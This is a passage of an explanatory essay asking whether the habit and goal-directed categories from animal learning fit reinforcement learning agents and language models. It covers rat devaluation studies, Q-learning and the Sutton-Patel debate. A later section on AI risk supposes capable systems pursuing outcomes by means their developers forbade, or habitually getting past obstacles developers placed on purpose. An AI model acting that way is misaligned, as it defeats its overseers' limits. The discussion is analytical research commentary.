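# Whether neuroscience's habit and goal-directed categories apply to language models and reinforcement learning agents

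## How psychologists tell habits from goal-directed actions, and how AI systems are trained

Psychologists who study learning distinguish between goal-directed actions and habits in animals and people. An animal chooses a goal-directed action for its expected outcome, and changes what it does when that outcome loses value or stops depending on the action. A habit is triggered by a situation, and the animal performs it whatever its outcome is now worth. For example, driving to a shop because the milk has run out is goal-directed, but setting out for the shop and ending up on the road to work is a habit.

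The distinction between habits and goal-directed actions took its present form in the 1980s, in experiments on rats pressing levers for food. Two decades later, in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, the neuroscientists Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) matched habits to "model-free" algorithms and goal-directed actions to "model-based" ones. Both kinds of algorithm come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. People who argue about what AI systems are like have since borrowed the distinction to ask whether a language model or a game-playing agent runs on habits or acts for the sake of outcomes. The answer matters because a system that runs on habits keeps doing what it did in training when circumstances change, while one that acts for outcomes may find new ways of reaching them.

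### A rat, a lever and a pellet

A hungry rat that gets a sugar pellet for pressing a lever will soon press briskly, but watching it press doesn't reveal why. The psychologist Edward Thorndike thought the pellet strengthens a connection between the situation and the movement, but is not itself part of what the rat learns. Edward Tolman thought the rat learns what pressing leads to, and presses because it wants a pellet. In *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, Drummond and Niv identify two situations in which these accounts make different predictions. If Tolman was right, the rat should press less once it no longer wants the pellet, or once pressing no longer produces it. If Thorndike was right, neither change should affect the pressing until new experience alters the connection.

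Outcome devaluation makes a reward worthless to the animal after training. In the version that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then withdrew the lever, gave the rats free pellets and injected some of the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. By the third of these sessions, the injected rats would not eat the pellets. A day later, the experimenters returned the lever, now disconnected from the dispenser, and the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start. Pressing had never made them ill, so they seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. Most psychologists accept this reading, though a few dispute it.

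The experiment would prove little if the lever still delivered pellets. A rat of Thorndike's sort would press, get a pellet it now finds revolting, and press less the next time, and after a few minutes it would look just like a rat of Tolman's sort. Psychologists therefore disconnect the lever and call this an extinction test, in which the rat has only its earlier learning to go on. Pressing falls off anyway when no pellets arrive, so experimenters compare the devalued group with rats that take the same test with their appetite for pellets intact. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual comparison group, which gets the same pellets and the same drug but on separate days, so that the rats never connect the two. Experimenters can also devalue a food more gently by letting the animal eat its fill just before the test.

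Contingency degradation leaves the pellet as good as ever and breaks its dependence on the lever. One can measure that dependence as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{pellet} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{pellet} \mid \text{no press})$$

If a press brings a pellet with probability 0.05 in any given second and not pressing brings nothing, $\Delta P$ is 0.05. The experimenter then adds free pellets, with probability 0.05 in each second in which the rat does not press, and $\Delta P$ falls to zero. Presses still produce pellets as often as before, so a rat that merely repeats whatever food has followed should keep pressing, while a rat that has learned what pressing does no longer has a reason to press. This test is less clean than devaluation in one respect, because pellets keep arriving while it runs, and even a rat that never thinks about outcomes could learn that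 not pressing is rewarded just as often.

Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, treat sensitivity to these two changes as the experimental mark of goal-directed action and insensitivity as the mark of habit. Both definitions concern only behaviour and leave open what happens inside the animal, which is partly why it is tempting to apply them to machines.

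### How much practice makes a habit

Adams then tested in 1982 whether practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. One group of rats trained until they had made 100 rewarded presses, and another until they had made 500. Both groups then learned to avoid the pellets and took the extinction test. Devaluation sharply reduced pressing in the 100-press group but made almost no difference in the 500-press group, which if anything pressed slightly more. Textbooks cite this result as proof that repetition creates habits, but Adams was more cautious. The last of the five experiments in the series found the effect again, along with evidence that it depended on how much experience the rats had with the pellets rather than how much they had practiced pressing.

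Later work with rats showed that no fixed number of repetitions produces a habit. In Bouton's laboratory, rats that could press freely for long stretches formed a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. When pellets were available only during a 30-second tone, rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. The difference came from how predictable the pellets were. With the same tone, rats that earned at least one pellet every time it sounded formed a habit, while rats that earned pellets on only half of the tones did not. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to their actions once the results become predictable. The habits were also reversible, since a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward could make a rat's pressing sensitive to the pellet's value again.

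The same animal can perform one action out of habit and another in pursuit of a goal. Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for food, and tested them when they were full. According to Drummond and Niv, the rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less, so by this test the lever press was habitual and the chain pull was goal-directed. But Daw and colleagues note that the earlier action in such sequences does drop off if the rat has first had a chance to eat the food while full, whereas a thoroughly trained habit persists even then. By that stricter standard, the lever press was somewhere between a habit and a goal-directed action.

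The best evidence for two mechanisms comes from rats with brain damage. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, makes overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again, while damage to the prelimbic cortex, nearer the front, makes moderately trained rats insensitive to it.

The evidence from humans is much weaker than the everyday idea of habit suggests. For years, only one experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had produced habits in people by overtraining. Sixteen people trained for one day, and fifteen for three days, to press keys for M&Ms and corn chips. Everyone then ate as much as they liked of one of the snacks. Those who had trained for three days were less inclined to stop pressing for the snack they were sick of.

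*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts, made between 2011 and 2016, to produce an effect of this kind. In the shock experiment, participants pressed a pedal to prevent a shock to the wrist, and the experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one side. In the slips-of-action task, cues appeared in quick succession, and participants had to withhold their response when a cue stood for a coin that had lost its value. The last two experiments closely followed Tricomi's. The Bayes factors in the table show how many times more probable the data are if longer training makes no difference to the effect of devaluation than if it does.

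| Task | People | Training compared | Did longer training make habits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Slight evidence against (Bayes factor 1.8) |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Unclear, but the longest-trained group was as flexible as the briefest-trained |
| Slips of action | 43 | 32 or 160 repetitions per cue, in the same people | Moderate evidence against (4.0) |
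| Snacks, New York | 64 | 2 sessions in one day or 12 over three days | Moderate evidence against (4.0) |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 session in one day or 6 over three days | Moderate evidence against (3.7) |

The people in these experiments had plenty of practice. In Amsterdam, those who trained for three days pressed about 11,400 times on average, compared with 2,100 for the others. They also responded to the change in value. In the shock experiment, responses to the cue for the disconnected electrode fell by 74 percentage points, while responses to the cue for the live one fell by 2. People still sometimes pressed for unwanted outcomes, most often in the two snack experiments, but extra training did not increase this.

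Several explanations are possible. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy and perhaps stressful brain scanner, while the replications took place outside one. De Wit and colleagues also mention a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days on average to form, so three days may be far too few. More fundamentally, they note that the devaluation test scores habit and goal-directed control on a single scale, so it cannot distinguish a strong habit from poor goal-directed control when a person keeps responding for a worthless outcome. They think current tasks mostly measure goal-directed control.

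Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, had more success by working outside the laboratory. They put a game on the phones of 133 people, who could open it at any hour to dig for gold worth real money. Each visit cost one unit of gold, and about one in three yielded fifteen units. On the third day for some players and the tenth for others, the game displayed a message that the player's warehouse was full, so further digging that day would earn nothing. Visits dropped in every group, but by less after long training. The paper's regression estimates imply that visits fell to about 12% of the previous day's level after short training, and to 23% and 28% in the two groups with long training.

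That is a real difference, although most of the digging stopped even after ten days. It is also somewhat fragile, because an index of flexibility that the experimenters had planned in advance, calculated for each player, was 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training. Another approach is to limit how long people have to respond. Overtrained participants tend to give their most practised response when they have to answer very fast, but they overcome this tendency when they have a little longer. Human habits evidently exist, but comparing an AI system with them means relying on behaviour that psychologists have trouble producing on demand.

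### Stored values and models

Reinforcement learning supplies a more exact vocabulary. At each moment an agent is in some state, which for the rat might be "in the box, lever present". It takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, a number that says how good the result was. A policy is the mapping from situations to actions that the agent carries out, and it may be a matter of probabilities: press with probability 0.9, groom with probability 0.1. A transition model says how likely each next state is, given the present state and an action. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define the value of an action $a$ in a state $s$ as the total reward that the agent can expect after taking it and following its policy $\pi$ from then on:

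$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^{2}r_3+\dots\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward that directly follows the action, $r_2$ is the reward one step later, and so on. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything that might happen, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Value is therefore a forecast of reward, so a good opening move in chess has a high value even if all the reward comes with the last move.

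An agent can make such a forecast in two ways. It can search, using a transition model to work out where an action and those after it would lead, then adding up the value of the expected outcomes. Or it can cache, keeping a running estimate of each action's value and correcting it a little after every try. Daw and colleagues built on this distinction, proposing that goal-directed actions come from search and habits from cached values. Neuroscientists usually mean cached-value control when they call behaviour "model-free", although the term has at least two other senses in discussions of AI.

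An example shows why this fits the devaluation results. Suppose a rat can press a lever or groom itself, and grooming is worth 0.1. During training, each press brought a pellet worth 1, so the cached value of pressing has settled at 1. A rat with a model knows separately that pressing leads to a pellet and that a pellet is worth 1. The experimenter then makes pellets sickening while the lever is out of reach, and their worth drops to 0. The rat with a model recalculates the value of pressing as the probability of a pellet times its present worth, which gives 1 × 0 = 0. Grooming is now worth more, so the rat grooms. The cached value does not include any record of the pellet, and the rat has had no chance to press the lever and correct it. It therefore stays at 1, and a rat that relies on it presses.

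We can use the same numbers to show why the test is run in extinction, with no pellets delivered. Suppose each press moves the cached value a tenth of the way towards the value of what the press brought. In extinction each press brings nothing, so the cached value falls from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.81, and drops below the value of grooming after 22 presses. It falls equally in rats that still like pellets and rats that do not, so any difference between the groups must come from something other than the cached value. If the lever delivered pellets during the test, the cached value would stay at 1 for the rats that like them and fall for the rats that do not, so the groups would differ even without a model.

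An animal can benefit from having both search and cached values because they have different strengths. Search is accurate when its model is accurate, and it adjusts immediately to changes, but it takes time and its errors accumulate with every step ahead. Cached values are quick to look up but need a lot of experience to become accurate. Daw and colleagues proposed that each controller also tracks the uncertainty of its estimates, and that the one with less uncertainty chooses the action. Search has less uncertainty early in training, but the cache does after hundreds of lever presses. The rule also explains the results for the lever and the chain, since the chain is one step from the food and search has little opportunity to make errors there. It also explains why rats that choose between two levers with different foods stay goal-directed for longer, since each lever gets only about half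 the practice.

### A task that tells the two choosers apart

Devaluation needs a sudden change and yields one measurement per animal. Daw designed the two-step task to measure the mixture of habit and goal-directed control continuously. In a version for children, the player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet on 70% of trials (the common transition) and to the other ship's planet on 30% (the rare transition). On the planet, the player asks one of two aliens for treasure. Each alien's chance of having treasure changes slowly during the game, so the player has to keep learning.

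Trials in which a rare transition leads to a reward can show whether a player is relying on cached values or a model of the task. Suppose that ship A usually flies to the red planet and ship B to the purple one. The player picks A, unexpectedly lands on purple, and gets treasure. A player who relies on cached values will tend to choose A again because that choice was just rewarded. A player with a model switches to B, reasoning that the purple planet is now worth more and that B usually goes there.

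Suppose every estimate starts at 0.5 and each reward of 1 moves an estimate a fifth of the way towards it. A player chooses ship A, makes a rare transition to the purple planet and finds treasure. For a player who relies on cached values, A rises to 0.6 and B stays at 0.5, so the player chooses A again. For a player with a model, the purple planet rises to 0.6 and red stays at 0.5. Ship A is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and ship B is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, so this player switches to B. If the rare transition ends without treasure, the cached-value player abandons A and the player with a model stays with it. After common transitions, both players repeat a rewarded choice and abandon an unrewarded one, so researchers cannot tell them apart from those trials.

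Adults show signs of using both cached values and a model of their environment. Drummond and Niv report that young children choose mostly as if by cached values and that the model's influence grows through adolescence. They also report that stress, or a second task that loads working memory, reduces this influence.

The two-step task has also produced evidence against the proposal that inspired it, that habits consist of cached values. If that were right, people who rely more on cached values in the task should adjust less well when an outcome loses its value. de Wit and colleagues cite three studies that tested this. In all three, the model-based score predicted how well people adjusted to devaluation, and the model-free score did not. Miller and colleagues also object to the proposal, because psychologists have long held that habits form through repetition whether or not a reward follows,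 and because the two kinds of computation largely overlap in brain imaging. They would instead classify cached values as goal-directed and define habits as repetition that involves no values. Equating "habitual" with "model-free" is therefore a contested hypothesis even in animals.

### Training a game-playing agent

A program can learn to play a video game from the images on the screen. The state is the last few images, the actions are joystick moves, and the reward is any change in the score. The policy is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose adjustable numbers are called weights. The weights start out random, so the program's play is random at first.

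A learning rule is the procedure that changes the policy during training. The standard example is Q-learning, in which the network outputs an estimated value for every possible move and the agent mostly takes the highest. After each move the rule computes

$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow \hat Q(s,a)+\eta\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')-\hat Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Say that the network valued a jump at 2. The jump gained 1 point and led to a position whose best move the network values at 3. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the jump now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, which is 1.7 more than expected. With $\eta$ at 0.1, the estimate moves up to 2.17. In practice the rule shifts the weights so that the network's output moves in that direction, which changes its estimates for similar screens as well. Over millions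 of moves, credit for a reward works its way back to the earlier moves that made it possible.

Other learning rules adjust the policy directly. After the agent plays a stretch of the game, these rules make the agent's moves more probable if the stretch went better than usual and less probable if it went worse. Many agents also use a second network to estimate values, and these estimates define what counts as usual.

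All of these training methods are model-free in the machine-learning sense, because the learning rule neither learns nor uses a model of how actions change the environment. The term describes only the training procedure, not what the trained network computes when it picks a move. Engineers can also build in a model, as in chess and Go programs that use the rules of the game to search ahead through possible moves and a learned estimate of value to judge the positions they reach. Carvalho and colleagues observe that this worked very well for board games but less well for video games, where a good model is hard to learn, so much research concentrated on methods without one.

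### Training a language model

A language model goes through more stages, and most of its training involves no reward. In the first stage, pretraining, developers split a large amount of existing text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the learning rule adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that token's probability, so it is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The network's predictions don't change the text that follows, so during pretraining it is trained on many descriptions of actions and their consequences but takes no actions that have consequences.

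A pretrained model continues whatever text it gets. Given a question, it may answer it, or it may add more questions in the style of an exam paper. Post-training turns the model into an assistant or an agent. Developers usually start by training it on chosen examples of good responses, using the same next-token rule as before. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and receives a score for each. For matters of taste, the score often comes from another network trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests.

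Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and three succeed. The learning rule raises the probability of the tokens in those three attempts and lowers it for the tokens in the other five. The terms of reinforcement learning apply here with little adjustment. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probabilities for that token. While the model is only writing, each transition to a new state just adds the chosen token to the text. When the model works as an agent that runs programs, searches the web or edits files, the new state also includes the results, which come back as text the model did not write. The reward may arrive only at the end, after hundreds of such steps.

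After developers release a model, its weights ordinarily stay the same, however well or badly a conversation goes. The model's behaviour can still change within a conversation, because everything said so far is part of its input. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a user who asks for shorter answers gets shorter answers from then on. The change ends with the conversation, unless the surrounding software saves notes and adds them to the input of the next one. More lasting changes require the developer to train the model again.

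## Three answers: trained systems are habitual, can be either, or are neither

Some people who compare these training methods with the rat experiments think that trained systems are habitual, because training strengthens whatever worked and the finished system just carries it out. Others think a network can become either habitual or goal-directed, since one that learns to take outcomes into account may earn more reward than one that doesn't. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that language models have no goals and don't learn from experience, which suggests that neither category fits them.

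### The case for habit

Daw and colleagues proposed that model-free algorithms correspond to habits in animals, and the case for calling trained systems habitual extends this pairing to machines. A rat that relies on cached values keeps pressing a lever for a pellet it no longer wants. An even simpler rat might store only which way to turn at each junction of a maze, without any values. If the food at the end of its usual route became worthless, it would keep taking that route until enough disappointing runs had changed the stored turns.

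A network that has learned a video game through model-free training looks like one of these rats. Once its weights stop changing, it can't even learn from disappointing runs. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Model-free training strengthens whatever computation came before a reward, without representing why the reward came.
2. Training leaves behind a policy, which maps each situation directly to an action.
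3. When the policy runs, no part of the system predicts what each action would lead to and compares what those outcomes are worth.
4. So a change in the worth of an outcome can't change the action until more training changes the policy.
5. An action that a situation triggers, whatever its outcome is now worth, is a habit. Trained policies are therefore habits.

Machine-learning researchers draw a similar distinction between direct and amortised optimisation. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes direct optimisers as systems that search for a good answer to each problem as it comes up. Amortised optimisers use a network trained in advance to go straight from problem to answer, which spreads the computation used in training over every later use. An image classifier, for example, turns pixels into label probabilities in one pass, without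 trying out labels to see which is best. Millidge classes model-free training as amortised and planning with a model as direct.

*Beren's “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*, a commentary on that essay, also classifies GPT models as amortised. It argues that future systems will probably be amortised too, because search becomes unwieldy outside simple settings such as board games and better algorithms are unlikely to fix this. It allows for hybrids that rely mostly on trained responses and plan when they need to.

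Another argument that trained systems are habitual is based on how an agent uses its estimates of value. The critic, a second network that estimates values, usually only supplies a training signal and doesn't help choose moves, much as dopamine is thought to train habits in the brain. In chess programs that search ahead, it does help choose moves, so predicted outcomes affect what they play. People can go further by choosing a goal, such as starting a business, and working backwards to the steps it requires. On this account, most reinforcement learning agents have only the arrangement that produces habits. But language models can do something like human planning when the software around them prompts them for a plan to reach a goal and then has them carry out each step. Someone can therefore think that most trained agents are habitual without thinking that every system containing a language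 model is.

The argument's most vulnerable claim is that no part of the system predicts outcomes. Engineers who use model-free training don't build in a part that does this, but training might produce one, and even people who describe most agents as habit learners accept that it could.

Another problem is that a habit can follow changes in value that the person has often experienced before. Someone who opens the fridge whenever they walk past it may, after many times finding nothing appealing on a full stomach, come to open it only when they are hungry. They don't have to picture a snack and ask whether they want it, because hunger has become part of what triggers the habit. Yet if an experimenter let them eat their fill and then watched them pass the fridge, they would leave it shut and appear to be goal-directed. Making a particular food sickening for the first time would be a better test,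 since the person has no experience of passing the fridge in that condition. Trained agents raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because their training may have included a great many changes in what is worth having.

### The case that a network can be either

If an experimenter uses a standard model-free learning rule to train a small network on a two-armed slot machine where only the left arm pays, the network learns to pull left. It receives no input and has no memory, so that is all it can learn. If the experimenter then freezes its weights and swaps the arms, it keeps pulling left forever. If training resumes, the network has to unlearn its preference for left before it can learn one for right, and it adapts about as slowly after every later swap.

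The experimenter then uses the same learning rule to train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network receives the results of its earlier pulls as input, and the arms swap from time to time during training. When the arms swap after its weights are frozen, the network pulls the wrong arm a few times, perhaps five, and then changes to the other one. Researchers call this meta-learning, because slow learning in the weights has produced much faster learning in the network's activity.

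A delay of about five pulls makes sense if the arms are unreliable. Suppose the good arm pays on 60% of pulls and the bad arm on 20%, and swaps are rare enough that the odds of a recent one are 1 to 20. The chance that a pull pays nothing is 80% if the arms have swapped and 40% if they haven't, so each losing pull doubles the odds of a swap. After four in a row the odds are 16 to 20 and it is still better to stay, but after five they are 32 to 20 and it is better to switch. A network that earns as much as possible in this game must behave as if it were calculating these odds, although the learning rule that trained it contains no probabilities of swaps and no model of the machine.

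People who draw a general lesson from this example reason as follows:

1. "Habitual" and "goal-directed" describe how a system chooses its actions, not how it came to choose that way.
2. A learning rule favours whatever computation earns reward, out of all those that the network is able to perform.
3. When circumstances vary, working out what is best now earns more than repeating a fixed response.
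4. A network with enough capacity, memory and varied training can therefore learn to choose by expected outcomes, even if the learning rule has no model.
5. So the fact that training was model-free doesn't settle whether a system is habitual or goal-directed.

Their favourite precedent is evolution, in which a process that can't plan produced people who can. Natural selection doesn't look ahead or model anything, yet people think several moves ahead in a game of Go because they want to win.

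Conversely, a planner can produce a system that doesn't plan. Planning is slow, so a developer may train a network to copy a planner's choices and then discard the planner. Even the recurrent network in the slot machine example might be replaceable by one line of code that repeats the last choice while recent rewards are high and switches when they are low.

That single line of code weakens the case for calling the recurrent network goal-directed, because it would behave much like the network after a swap and clearly doesn't work out any consequences. Both also need several failures before they change their behavior, whereas Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less from the start of the test, even though pressing had never led to a bad result. Extinction tests are designed to rule out this kind of learning. By that standard, the network's recovery shows only that a system with frozen weights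 can still adapt.

The example becomes stronger if the network also gets a signal indicating which arm now pays. It can then learn to switch without failing first, like a person who hears that someone has moved the cheese. But the network may have learned only to follow the signal, just as the person at the fridge learned to act on hunger. To show that the network takes outcomes into account, an experimenter would have to change the value of those outcomes in a way that training never covered. The slot machine example refutes the claim that model-free training must produce fixed responses, but it is too simple to show that such training produces planning. The evidence for planning comes from harder games and larger networks.

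Defenders of this view extend it to language models, which learn mostly from text that people wrote while pursuing goals. A large enough model trained on enough of this text might learn to choose as those people did, but a small model, or a large one trained on random strings of words, would not. On this account, whether a model acts for outcomes depends much more on its size, its data and how long it trained than on the name of its learning rule.

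### The case that neither fits

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, put his view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview published in September 2025, *Richard Sutton*. He was arguing about what intelligence requires, not about how to sort language models into psychologists' categories. But habits and goal-directed actions both belong to an animal that wants things and learns from what follows its actions, and Sutton denies that language models do either. In his terms, the argument is:

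1. To have a goal is to have a standard by which some results are better than others. In reinforcement learning, reward provides the standard.
2. To learn from experience is to act, see what happens, and change when the result is unexpected. Animals do this all their lives.
3. A language model learns from examples of the form "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". It learns what a person would say, not what will happen.
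4. Predicting the next token has no effect on what that token is, so it isn't a goal. Without a goal, there is no right thing for the model to say.
5. Once the model is in use, unexpected events don't change it, so it can't be surprised in the way that learning requires.
6. A language model therefore has no goals and no experience to learn from. Since habits and goal-directed actions depend on both, neither category applies.

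The second half of the last step goes beyond what Sutton told Patel. Someone could accept everything before it and conclude that language models are habitual, because a system with no goals can hardly be goal-directed. But animals form habits by trying things out, which counts against that conclusion. A rat presses a lever out of habit because pressing it earlier produced food, whereas a pretrained model was trained only on records of what people did.

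Patel disputed several of these steps. A model working on a mathematics problem will often write that its approach is mistaken and start again, which looks like a response to something unexpected. Sutton repeated that such a model makes no changes in response to what happens, but he didn't explain what it was doing when it started again. His former student Khurram Javed gave a better answer in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). Javed accepts that new text changes a model's state and therefore its predictions. But he says the model learned how to respond to such text during training, and its weights don't change any further. The remaining dispute is over whether in-context learning counts as learning in the relevant sense.

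Patel also pointed out that an AI system had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked whether it didn't have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton said that mathematics is different because the consequences of a step can be computed rather than discovered in the world. "There they can have a goal to find the proof," he said, and agreed that training in some way gives them that goal. This concession is significant because post-training often includes problems of this kind. Sutton's claim that language models have no goals therefore applies most clearly to models that have only been pretrained.

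They also disagreed about children. Patel thinks children learn a great deal by imitation, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out how to hunt seals in the Arctic from first principles, so people have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but considers such learning a small addition to trial and error. He said that an infant waving its arms has no examples of the right muscle movements to copy, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school.

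A few days later, Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, argued that imitation and reinforcement learning differ only in degree. Next-token training, in Patel's view, is reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts for one token and the reward depends on how good the prediction was. We can check how close the two are. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$. If it guessed one token at random from its own probabilities and earned a reward of 1 for a correct guess, its expected reward would be $p$. Writing $\nabla$ for the direction in which a change to the weights raises a quantity fastest, learning from this reward would on average push the weights by

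$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$$

Next-token training pushes the model's weights by $\nabla \log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. Rewarding correct guesses pushes them in the same direction, but on average the push is half as strong when $p$ is 0.5 and a thousand times weaker when $p$ is 0.001. So Patel is right that the two are closely related, though a model that learned by guessing would make almost no progress on tokens it considered unlikely. The calculation doesn't address Sutton's complaint that the model's guess has no influence on what comes next.

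Patel also objects to how Sutton uses the term "world model". Language models can explain biology or history flexibly and coherently, and Patel argues that denying that they represent the world means defining a world model by how a system acquired it rather than by what the system can do with it. Those who think a network can be either habitual or goal-directed make a similar argument about goals. Patel adds that AI developers are reversing nature's order. Evolution produced animals that learn from reward, some of which then learned to imitate, while developers start with imitation and use reinforcement learning to make the result "a coherent agent with goals and self-awareness".

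Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, listened to the interview and agreed with Sutton that animals don't learn from examples of correct actions. An animal may watch another animal do something, but nobody moves its muscles for it. But Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, doubts that animals learn from scratch either. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could never do if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random. Most of that ability comes from evolution. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a network on documents from the internet. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way of giving a network something to start from. He prefers to call the result a ghost rather than an animal, because it is an imperfect replica distilled from human documents.

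Karpathy thinks the difference between ghosts and animals could change, however. He suggests that it may come from where training starts, so further training could make ghosts more like animals, although the two might also grow further apart, as planes did from birds. In a later interview with Patel, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Karpathy said that developers should try to make ghosts more animal-like. If the difference does come from the starting point, "neither" could be the right answer for a pretrained model but no longer apply after enough reinforcement learning.

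Both men held to their views in 2026. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton repeated that no animal learns from examples of correct outputs and that a language model's weights never change in use. He also called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, and estimated that fluent language use makes up 20 or 25 percent of intelligence. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, still describes language models as ghosts, but calls the idea "a little philosophical" and isn't sure it has any direct practical use. In the same conversation, he said he had trusted coding agents with more and more of his work since December 2025. He evidently doesn't think a system has to resemble an animal to be competent.

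### What follows if trained systems are habitual

The choice between these answers matters for an argument about the dangers of AI. Some people fear that a capable system will look for ways to bring about an outcome, including ways its developers never thought of and would have forbidden. Others object that deep learning instead produces heuristic policies, which are large collections of rules tied to particular situations, with no search over outcomes. When its rules stop fitting the situation, such a system would fail or do something useless rather than look for another way to reach the same outcome.

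If trained systems are habitual, decades of animal research support this objection. A related argument holds that reward shapes what a system does without becoming something the system tries to get. If a network can be either habitual or goal-directed, the objection needs evidence about that particular network. If neither category fits, experiments on rats can't settle the matter, though someone who agrees with Sutton that language models have no goals might reach the same conclusion for a different reason.

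However, even a system that acts entirely from habit may be good at bringing about outcomes. Drummond and Niv stress that habits aren't irrational or blind to context. A person who walks home out of habit still turns left at the correct intersection, and the habit exists because turning there has always got them home. A habit reflects an action's past outcomes, and the action will keep having those outcomes while the world stays the same.

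The same point applies to two programs that play perfect noughts and crosses. One searches through every possible continuation before it moves, and the other looks up the best move for each position in a table. Only the first takes outcomes into account, but if it generated the table, an opponent couldn't tell the programs apart under the normal rules. If the rules change so that a player who gets three in a row loses, the searching program needs only the new rule to start avoiding three in a row, while the other keeps making what used to be winning moves. Changing the rule reveals this difference between the programs, as outcome devaluation does in rats.

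How much a habitual system can achieve therefore depends on how many situations its training covered. An agent trained on thousands of tasks with obstacles may learn the habit of trying another approach whenever one fails. It would then get around many obstacles, including some its developers put there on purpose, without considering what getting past them would achieve. The objection is more convincing for situations unlike any in training, where a system that searches could still find a solution but one that relies on habit probably couldn't.

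A system can also be neither goal-directed nor habitual. A robot that twitches constantly and a program that always picks the action whose name begins with A both act without regard to outcomes. But their behaviors aren't habits in the psychologists' sense, because they didn't form by working well in some earlier situation. A system that fails a devaluation test may therefore have habits, or it may be neither habitual nor goal-directed.

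### Where the answers part

The three answers disagree on five points:

- **What "model-free" means.** The case for habit moves from a fact about training to a claim about how the trained system chooses. The view that a network can be either treats these as separate matters.
- **Whether training without a model rules out planning.** One side expects such training to produce stored responses, and the other expects planning to appear wherever it earns enough reward.
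- **What plays the part of reward.** Animals have hunger, pain and other innate sources of value. The answers differ on whether a score used in training gives a system anything comparable.
- **What pretraining by imitation does.** It might instil habits, teach a model to choose as goal-directed people do, or produce something with no counterpart in animals.
- **What follows from weights that stop changing.** Fixed weights could mean fixed habits, or they could leave room for a system that adapts through its input. For Sutton, they mean that the system has stopped learning.

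## Three meanings of "model-free"

The argument that trained systems are habitual starts from their model-free training, but people use "model-free" to mean three different things. In machine learning, it describes a learning rule that has no model of the environment. In neuroscience, it usually describes cached-value control, a way of choosing actions using stored estimates of their value. In informal talk about AI, it often suggests a heuristic policy that doesn't search over outcomes. A system can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

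The broader term "reinforcement learning" causes similar trouble. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, distinguish its meanings in three fields. Computer scientists mean a class of problems and algorithms in which a system learns from a single number and tries to maximize its total over time. Psychologists mean learning in which an animal does something more often because a valued outcome followed. Neuroscientists mean changes to connections in the brain, mostly those that depend on dopamine. A rat learning to press a lever may be an example of all three, while a language model in post-training is clearly an example only of the first. Collins and Cockburn warn that debate can become counterproductive when fields use one label differently, even one as well defined as "model-free".

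### Learning without a model

Suppose an agent has a model, so that it knows the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching each state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It also knows the reward $r(s,a)$. It can then calculate the value of an action by averaging over everywhere the action might lead:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The Q-learning update has no such average. After each action, it moves the estimated value a little way towards

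$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')$$

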